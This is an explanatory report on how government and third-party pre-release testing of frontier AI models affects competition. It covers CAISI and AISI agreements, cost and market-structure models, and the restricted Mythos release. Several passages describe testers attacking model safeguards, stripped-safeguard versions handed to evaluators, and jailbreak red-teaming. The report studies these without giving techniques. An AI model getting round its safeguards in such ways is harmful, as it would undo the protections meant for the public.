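# How Testing AI Models Before Release Affects Competition Between Large and Small Developers

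## How testing before release can affect competition

In pre-release testing, a government or an outside evaluator examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the public can use it. The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all now arrange, encourage or require some form of this testing, often aimed at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. The purpose is to find dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, before millions of people have the model.

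Critics argue that testing is a minor expense for the largest developers but a major one for small developers, so a safety rule ends up protecting the firms that prompted it. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, warned that compulsory tests could help American developers "thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture", meaning the use of a regulator by the industry it regulates. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argued for mandatory vetting, noting that the United States has long regulated products that affect public health and safety before they go on sale. Both could be right, since a test can make the public safer and also reduce competition. Whether it reduces competition depends on the details of the requirement.

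### What a test involves, and who conducts it

In a typical test, the developer gives testers access to a finished or nearly finished model. The testers give it tasks that reveal dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and try to get around the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. After seeing the results, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead. How much the testers learn depends on how much access they have. At the most limited level, they send requests through the same interface as any customer (an API) and read the answers. Drawing on earlier work by Casper and colleagues, Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, which requires access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the training data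 and the logs of the developer's own evaluations.

Only large developers take part in the testing arrangements described here. In the United States the main tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works by voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered it their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and questions whether CAISI's evaluations are independent of industry influence. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, also gets models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work, though Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wants to review American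 models first.

The usefulness of a test also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A closed model stays on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can patch or withdraw it if something goes wrong. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how the provider keeps this control even when business customers want their own version. Customers upload specialised data, the provider fine-tunes the model on it (trains the existing model a little further), and customers pay one fee for the fine-tuning and another for use, without ever holding the parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies, so a bad test result can keep the model out of circulation only if it comes before release.

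Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that dividing AI systems into open and closed is too crude, since a developer can open some components of a system and keep others closed. They also point out that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Not all developers of open-weight models are small, so a rule that exempts those models from testing may exempt some very rich companies.

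### Four channels

The most obvious way testing can favour large developers is through fixed compliance costs, the costs of obeying a rule that do not grow with a firm's sales. A developer has to prepare the model for the testers, write the documentation, take legal advice and repeat the work if the findings lead to changes. A model with a hundred million users needs much the same test as one with ten thousand, so a large developer can spread the cost over far more sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out and disputes the usual version of this argument, in which a startup that depends on venture funding must choose between complying and surviving.

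Delay would do harm even if the test were free. Under one proposal, which the James Madison Institute cites with approval, laboratories would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. During those weeks the developer pays its staff and computing bills but earns nothing from the new model. A firm with older products on sale has income to cover the wait, while a startup with one product has only its savings. Models also become outdated quickly. If one stays competitive for six months, a month of waiting uses up a sixth of its commercial life, whatever the developer's size.

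Testing also imposes a visibility burden, which is the cost and risk of letting outsiders see unreleased models, safeguards and internal records. The deep access that Burnat and Davidson describe improves the test but increases this risk, because weights can leak and a record of how the safeguards failed could help an attacker. Guarding against this takes secure computers, vetted staff and careful contracts, much of which a large laboratory already has for its own reasons. However, the burden does not always fall hardest on small developers. An open-weight developer is about to publish its weights anyway, so it gives up little secrecy by showing them to a tester first, whereas a closed laboratory exposes the asset on which all its revenue depends.

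The last way testing can affect competition is through early knowledge of the rules, or influence over them. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that a firm that knows what a review will require can build for it, while other firms must guess. The article was responding to an American review framework that the government had not published. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that could see it, and in September 2026 a coalition of more than 25 organisations asked the White House to release it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a published list could show an adversary what nobody is checking. But a government can do that and still announce who conducts the review and how long it takes, and a small developer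 planning a launch needs the timetable far more than the questions.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews the blueprint provision by provision. A company of ten people does not have that kind of access to Congress. But access is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the firms that train frontier models know a good deal about how to test them, and a legislature that refused to hear them would probably write worse rules.

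### An illustrative example

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a test costs a developer $5 million in total and delays release by 30 days.

| Illustrative figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| $5 million as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 10% |
| Development project | $1 billion training run | $1 million fine-tuning project |
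| $5 million relative to the project | 0.5% | five times the cost |
| Revenue over 30 days | about $822 million | about $4.1 million |

The $5 million would have little effect on the large developer. For the small one, it is a tenth of revenue, and it would raise the cost of a $1 million fine-tuning project to $6 million, which few people would start. The delay also does harm, because a firm with no income and enough cash for a year spends about 8% of that cash in 30 days.

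If all of a firm's sales depended on the delayed model, the large developer would lose about two hundred times as many dollars as the small one, but both would lose the same 8% of annual revenue. Unlike a fixed fee, lost sales from delay grow with the size of the firm, so a large developer has good reason to dislike a slow test even when it can easily afford an expensive one. Waiting is dangerous for the small firm because it may run out of money before the sales arrive.

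This assumes that the rule applies to both firms. The result can reverse if the rule has a coverage threshold, meaning a level of revenue, computing power, spending or capability above which it applies. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, the small developer pays nothing and the $5 million becomes a trivial handicap for the large one. The main concern is then a third firm growing from $495 million to $505 million, because its next $10 million of sales would trigger the $5 million cost. A threshold based on capability ignores size, so the rule would cover even a tiny laboratory with an unusually capable model.

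Fine-tuned models raise the same question. If every modified version counts as a new model, the $1 million project needs its own $5 million test. If the test of the original model is enough, the project needs no further test, although the original model's provider may recover part of its costs through the fees that Qian and colleagues describe. Coverage can also change while a developer is making its plans. In early August 2026, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported an exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported preparations to include powerful open-weight models.

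### Why an established firm might welcome the rule

Economists suspected that established firms favored regulation long before AI models were tested. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry would gain more from government limits on entry than from a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

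Stigler's trucking example is closer to a technical safety standard. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Stigler found that states with better roads set looser limits, as a regulator serving the public would, but so did states where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. The limits therefore served a real purpose but were also shaped by interested parties.

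A pre-release test restricts entry to the market only if a model that fails it, or never gets tested, cannot be released. A test that only informs the developer is a milder measure. This is why proposals to require approval before release draw particular criticism. In the spring of 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of requiring advanced systems to be "proven safe", much as drug regulation does. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues in response that technical decisions become political once a release needs the government's permission, and that AI models resemble software or publishing more than they resemble drugs.

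Stigler's "as a rule" now looks too strong. An essay in ProMarket, a journal of the research centre named after him, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now credit him with the idea. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule may do good on balance for health or safety and still carry costs that established firms handle far better than small innovators. Peltzman's version is more useful here and doesn't assume a conspiracy.

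A dominant firm could gain from a testing requirement that raises its rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this strategy with cutting prices to drive rivals out. A firm that cuts prices loses money at once in the hope of profits later, whereas one that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, and may spend very little to do it. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

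They model a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that take its price as given. When the fringe's costs go up, the small firms produce less and the price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its own output unchanged, it gains whenever the price rises by more than its own average cost. From their equations the rise in price is

Δp = ΔMC × (1 − σ)e / ((1 − σ)e + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, and e and d measure how strongly the fringe's supply and the customers' demand respond to price. Take e = 1 and d = 0.5, again purely for illustration. With half the market in the dominant firm's hands, a $10 increase in the fringe's marginal cost lifts the price by $5. With nine-tenths of the market it lifts the price by only about $1.70. Customers who can easily go without reduce the gain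 too, and if demand is perfectly elastic it disappears. So a firm that already has nearly everything gains little per unit from hampering the remainder.

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A test paid for once per model is a fixed cost, so it does not raise the cost of serving another customer. It leaves a surviving small firm's output and prices unchanged, but harms competition by pushing firms out of the market or keeping them from starting. Salop and Scheffman also allow for this effect. The signs of harm from a testing rule would therefore be fewer launches and fewer new firms, with higher prices only as a consequence.

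### How many firms a market can hold

John Sutton developed a theory of how many firms a fixed cost will push out of a market. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 1999) sets out its simplest form as a two-stage game. Firms first decide whether to enter by paying a sunk cost, which they cannot get back. Those that enter then compete on price. Firms keep entering until the profit each can expect only just covers the entry cost. The number of firms rises with the size of the market and falls with the cost of entry.

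In a textbook model, N identical firms compete by choosing quantities, customers spend a fixed total S, and each firm earns a gross profit of S/N². Firms enter until that profit equals the entry cost f, so the market supports N = √(S/f) firms. If customers spend $100 million on specialised models and entry costs $1 million, the price of the fine-tuning project above, the market supports ten firms. Adding a $5 million test to the cost of entry reduces that number to four. In a frontier market where customers spend $10 billion and entry costs $1 billion, the market supports three firms with or without the test.

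Entry to the frontier has no fixed price, however. In many industries, firms choose how much to sink into research or advertising because the spending makes their products more attractive. When the market grows, they spend more, so growth doesn't attract many new competitors, and concentration need not fall towards zero however large the market becomes. Sutton (2007) tested his theory of such markets on twenty food and drink markets in six countries in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991. Spending on frontier training looks much more like this kind of spending than a fixed entry cost, since developers choose how much to spend and a bigger prize justifies a bigger training run. If so, frontier AI will have few sellers with or without tests. A testing rule could change the number of competitors only at the cheaper end of the market, and only if it covers developers there.

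Economists usually measure market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, with the Herfindahl index. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm leaves and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the shares become about 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2, and the index rises to about 3,580. If the largest firm takes all of the departing firm's customers instead, the index rises to 3,800.

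The index is a poor measure of the harm that critics of testing describe. If the smallest firm in the example were split into one with 9% of the market and one with 1%, the exit of the 1% firm would move the index by only about 60 points. An open-weight project that gives its model away may have no measurable share at all, and the index doesn't count companies that never started. A rise in the index also doesn't necessarily mean that competition has weakened. Symeonidis studied British manufacturing after a 1956 law had broken up price agreements between firms, and found that tougher price competition increased concentration. The five largest firms' combined share rose by about six percentage points in industries where technology largely determined the cost of entry.

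### What weakens the case against testing

Governments often exempt small firms from rules that burden them. Stigler expected this because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on privacy law that found uniform duties burden small firms most, and commends India's data protection law for reserving the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data. An exemption addresses the problem of fixed costs, but it does less for a company just below the threshold and nothing for safety if a dangerous model comes from a small laboratory.

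A second reply is that small firms would not train frontier models even without testing. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes concentration to the growing fixed costs of training, scarce high-quality data and competition for talent. In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. On this view, a firm that can raise a billion dollars for a training run will not give up over a $5 million test. This seems right for firms that train from scratch, but not for those that fine-tune someone else's model, whose costs are low enough for the test to matter.

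*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, extends this reply. It argues that most of the economic gain will probably come from using AI, and that competition may pass much of the value on to users, so governments should care more about adoption than about barriers to advanced development. But adoption depends on who sells the models. Ramzanali and Wheeler complain that the big providers also build and invest in applications, and so compete with the startups that pay them for access. An independent supplier, perhaps an open-weight one, would be useful to those startups even if it never reached the frontier.

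Finally, a test might help newcomers. A bank will buy from a famous laboratory on its reputation but has no way of judging an unknown one, and a pass from a trusted examiner could stand in for that reputation. The argument is good, but little evidence supports it so far. The closest support is a theoretical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), in which business customers bear costs when an AI model is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. This does not show that a certificate moves customers from a known seller to an unknown one, and Burnat and Davidson give a reason to doubt that it does, since a customer that has built its work around one model finds it costly to switch. The benefit also depends on who may take the test, because if a government examines only the firms it has invited, the certificate goes to those that need it least.

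### The questions to put to each regime

Theory alone does not show whether testing before release increases or reduces competition, so particular testing regimes have to be examined. The same four questions apply to each.

1. Whom does the rule cover? The threshold decides whether the burden falls on the dominant firms, on their challengers or on everybody, and it matters whether fine-tuned and open-weight models count.
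2. What does compliance cost? The sum should include the weeks of waiting and the exposure of confidential material as well as the money, and it means little until one sets it against the size of the firm or the project.
3. Who sees the rules, and how early? A developer that learns the timetable and the triggers on the day of its own review is at a disadvantage to one that read them in draft.
4. What happened to smaller developers? Departures, cancelled releases and a fall in the number of new firms would all count as evidence, provided that something other than the cost of training explains them.

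## Testing agreements between governments and the largest labs

The mildest form of pre-release testing is an agreement that a developer is free to decline. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two US agreements of this kind in August 2024, with the body that later became CAISI. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

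Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that Google DeepMind was already sharing models in September 2025 without having signed an agreement, although no rule required it to. Hersey saw the large developers' cooperation as part of an effort to avoid strict American and British rules. Critics usually suspect large developers of trying to raise their rivals' costs, which is almost the opposite motive. A firm with that aim would want a compulsory test that also covered its rivals, but these firms were volunteering for one that covered only themselves.

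By June 2026 Meta was the last major American developer that had not signed a testing agreement, and the administration was pressing it to do so, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) also reported the pressure and noted that the programme was still officially voluntary. Declining may therefore have political consequences for a developer. In this case the pressure fell on one of the richest companies in the world, as one would expect of a scheme aimed at the most capable models.

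### What a developer hands over

CAISI receives models before their public release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. If a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The altered version lets them measure abilities such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. They can then attack the ordinary version to test its safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities and very strong safeguards may still be fit for release, at least if its developer keeps control of it.

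The stripped version must be among the most sensitive things a closed laboratory shows to outsiders. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the testing, so several outsiders may see it. CAISI gathers their comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from different agencies.

The company's staff also have to prepare the special version, keep it running, answer the testers' questions and check what they find. The agreements allow for testing in classified environments as well, which generally requires employees with security clearances and computers approved for secret material. A startup would have to apply for these clearances and approvals first, while a company that already does classified work for the government has some of them.

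In return, the developer learns things about its model that it could hardly learn otherwise. When the UK founded its testing body, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can evaluate national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A private contractor cannot easily check a model's answers about a weapon if the correct answers are secret. On this view, the agreements give five very large companies a valuable service that a small developer might reasonably want too.

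### What an evaluation costs

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Others may have taken place after release, which the agreements also provide for, but NIST gives no breakdown. NIST also does not explain in its announcement how CAISI chooses which models to evaluate. CAISI has tested Chinese models as well, so a developer does not need an agreement for CAISI to test its models.

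The testing bodies' budgets give some idea of the cost. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, says CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) gives the British figure as £80 million. That is $104 million at $1.30 to the pound, which would make CAISI's budget closer to a tenth.

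If CAISI had $10 million a year throughout the 20 months between the first agreements and the May announcement, it would have spent about $17 million, or at most $420,000 of its own money per evaluation. The true average must be lower, because CAISI also does research and works on standards. But the calculation leaves out what other agencies pay evaluators, and individual evaluations may range from very little for a quick check of a minor update to millions of dollars for a classified study of a new frontier model.

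Much of the expense is probably specialist staff. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, described a technical team that had grown to more than 30 researchers. In April of that year, the institute tested publicly available models in four areas: cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. An expert in one of these areas is not much use in another, so even a small testing body needs several kinds of specialists to do a full evaluation.

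These are the testers' costs. NIST published no figure for what an evaluation costs the developer. In a hypothetical case where a test occupies four engineers for six weeks, and each costs the firm $400,000 a year, the staff time comes to about $185,000. Legal advice, security and computing would add to that, perhaps by a lot. Losing four engineers for six weeks would barely affect a laboratory with thousands of employees, but a startup of ten would lose two-fifths of its workforce, which might harm it more than the expense.

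### Whether a small agency rations access

Forty evaluations in 20 months is two a month. Five companies that each released five models or major updates a year would fill that schedule alone. CAISI would have good reason to test the most capable models first, so a small developer could wait a long time. A small agency could therefore ration access because it has too few testers, even without favouritism.

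Turnover at CAISI makes the shortage look worse. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next resigned after a few months, and other staff left too. ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of its parent institute was acting director. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI's motives are open to suspicion, but a better-funded centre would have more room for other firms, which would work against any aim of shutting them out.

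CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. The halt probably matters more to small developers than to large ones. A company with an agreement can learn about its own model directly from the testers, while a startup without one had only the public reports, which showed what the government tested for and how other companies' models performed. The startup might also have used them to choose a safer model to build on.

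It is also unclear who will control the queue for testing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, of a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told AP that people at the centre were already being asked to report to the White House informally. Some critics fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Small developers also have reason to worry, because large companies can get a hearing at the White House much more easily.

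This evidence makes rationing plausible but does not prove it. The five companies with known agreements are all large or very well funded, which is consistent with rationing but also with CAISI having unlimited staff and giving priority to frontier models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing whether a smaller laboratory with a highly capable model had asked for an evaluation, and how CAISI responded. NIST's announcement does not mention smaller laboratories, a way to apply or any refusals. CAISI could largely settle the question, with almost no effort, by publishing the number of requests and the average wait.

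Even if CAISI does ration its tests, a developer that cannot get one can still release its model, and loses only the findings and whatever reassurance they might give customers. If the government required the same test before release, a shortage of testers would keep small firms off the market even if the test were free.

### Britain's tester and its American suppliers

Britain has a much larger testing body but depends on other countries for most of the models it tests. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, examines leading systems before and after release and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Like CAISI, it relies on the developers' consent.

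In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The stated purpose of the request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. In remarks to Politico that Stan quotes, a senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model there.

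The Telegraph reported that by 11 October the administration had dropped the request, and American developers could again show models to AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. Still, for a few weeks, a Washington office's request to two companies meant that the best-funded government testing body in the world could lose access to the models it most wanted to see.

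In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee it access to models before release. Nor can cooperation guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model, the lack of any power to stop a release, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

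On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She also contrasted AISI's £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He argued that passing a law would not make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). According to Business Quarter, he reasoned that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, where a British law can do little to slow it. If Britain acted alone, developers might keep their models out of the country, and British organisations would lose the tools they need to defend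 themselves against other people's AI. The government prefers to seek common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

Whether Reynolds is right depends on how many developers would leave. A company with millions of British customers would give up a lot of revenue to avoid one more test, especially if it had already done similar work for CAISI. A small foreign developer with a few hundred British customers might well decide the test was not worth the trouble. If so, a compulsory British test would drive away small suppliers first, and British buyers would depend more on the large ones. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger as a point about competition than as a prediction that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models.

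His government has not ruled out compulsion. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The two positions are compatible, because a power to test a particular company when there is cause for concern is different from a duty on every company to pass a test before release. In an ordinary year, the power costs a small firm less than the duty would, but it is harder to plan for because the firm cannot know whether officials will ever use it or how long a test would take.

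### What a second testing body would cost

A small firm with no testing agreements currently pays nothing extra because there are two testing bodies. It would face these costs if it wanted approval from both, or if both countries made testing compulsory.

The firm's cost would depend on how much of its work for the first test it could reuse for the second. If AISI accepted the same documents and the same special version of the model, the firm would mostly just have more questions to answer. If each body required its own format, security rules and contract, the firm would pay the fixed cost twice. In the $100 million market of the earlier entry model, one $5 million test cuts the number of firms from ten to four, and a second at the same price would cut it to three. The first test causes most of the damage, but losing another firm would still be serious in a market with only four.

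Developers also wait longer if the tests run one after the other. Suppose each test takes 30 days, the length of the access window in the June 2026 American executive order. If both bodies test at the same time, the developer waits 30 days. If the second can start only after the first has finished, as the US government wanted in September, the developer waits 60 days, a third of the commercial life of a model that stays competitive for six months. A developer can release a model before a voluntary test finishes, but could not do so if both countries made testing compulsory. Agreement between the governments on a shared test would then be worth more to a small firm than a discount from either of them.

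### The firms without agreements

Defenders of the agreements argue that testing doesn't favour large developers, because small ones have no obligations under the agreements. The large laboratories provide the staff, give testers access to their unreleased models and accept any delay. A small competitor can release its model whenever it likes, and may even gain a few weeks on them. The defenders are right about the direct burdens. If anything, the voluntary agreements slightly handicap the companies that sign them.

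Testing agreements with large labs could still disadvantage smaller developers indirectly. A startup that builds its product on a large lab's model has to wait whenever testing delays that model. Companies that work with the testers for years also help shape what a normal test looks like, and Hersey described OpenAI and Anthropic as building cosier relationships with the testing bodies. If a legislature later makes the usual test compulsory, it will probably suit the companies that the testers already work with. These effects are not a burden on smaller developers today, but they are a reason to care how other developers might get access to testing.

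Governments can share testing tools with developers that have no agreement. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, as open-source software, so any developer can use it to test its own model without first writing the basic software. This removes part of the fixed cost of testing. The developer still has to pay for computing and for people who can design good tests and interpret the results, and it still can't use tests that are kept secret. Because the developer runs the tests itself, a customer who doubts its word has only slightly more reason to believe the result.

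The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has made a more ambitious proposal. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims currently rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This overlooks CAISI and AISI, though the omission is more understandable given CAISI's silence since the summer. Under the proposal, the federal government would set up a clearinghouse to accredit private auditors against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign auditors to them so that no auditor had to please a client to be rehired.

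The memo's funding plan is meant to help new auditing firms get started, which would benefit small developers only indirectly, by increasing the supply of auditors. How much small developers paid would depend on how the clearinghouse set its fees. A flat fee, like other fixed costs, would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A fee of 0.05% of revenue would come to $5 million for a developer with sales of $10 billion and $25,000 for one with sales of $50 million. But the large developer would then be paying for other firms' audits, and it could refuse to join an opt-in scheme. Congress would have to offer it something in exchange, such as some protection from lawsuits, or make the fee compulsory.

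Neutral assignment of auditors could matter to small developers as much as the price of an audit. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that large American laboratories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They have also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. If there are only a few competent auditors, these companies can book most of them and outbid other developers for the rest. A clearinghouse could reserve some places for smaller firms. Without one, the shortage of testers at CAISI could reappear in the private market.

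## The restricted release and withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos-class models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, although no government required it to. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

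### Who got early access

The launch partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four technology manufacturers (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. All except the Linux Foundation are very large companies. Anthropic also promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, which would be about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so.

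About 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries joined in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect the public quickly, but it favours large organisations, since few small companies have software on which 100 million people depend. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company admitted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The 200 or so partners were therefore at most about 0.1% of those with a use for the model.

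Early access let CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks practise with a tool that competing security firms outside the programme could not buy. The public version released in June did little to close this gap. Anthropic set it to block penetration testing (simulated break-ins that a client pays for) and exploit writing, which make up much of a small penetration-testing firm's work. The blocks were to remain until Anthropic had better ways to recognise legitimate users.

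The excluded firms could still scan code with Anthropic's older public models, and open-source maintainers could apply for access to Mythos. In October, six months after the first partners got access, security teams could apply to an expanded verification programme with three levels of access. It is unknown how many customers the excluded firms lost because of the wait. But Anthropic, a private company, caused the wait and might have done so under any testing regime.

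### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

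At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. That evening Willison ran a script that greeted Fable about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that Fable stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. and that an error message told him to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

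### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", so the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its overseas customers.

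The department also had to treat use of a model over the internet as an export, although the customer never receives a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as new. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

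Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to exclude all foreign nationals was to suspend access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Such controls would be largely a fixed compliance cost, because a developer would have to build them before it could safely sell to anyone, although an outside supplier might charge for each user checked.

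### Two accounts of the dispute

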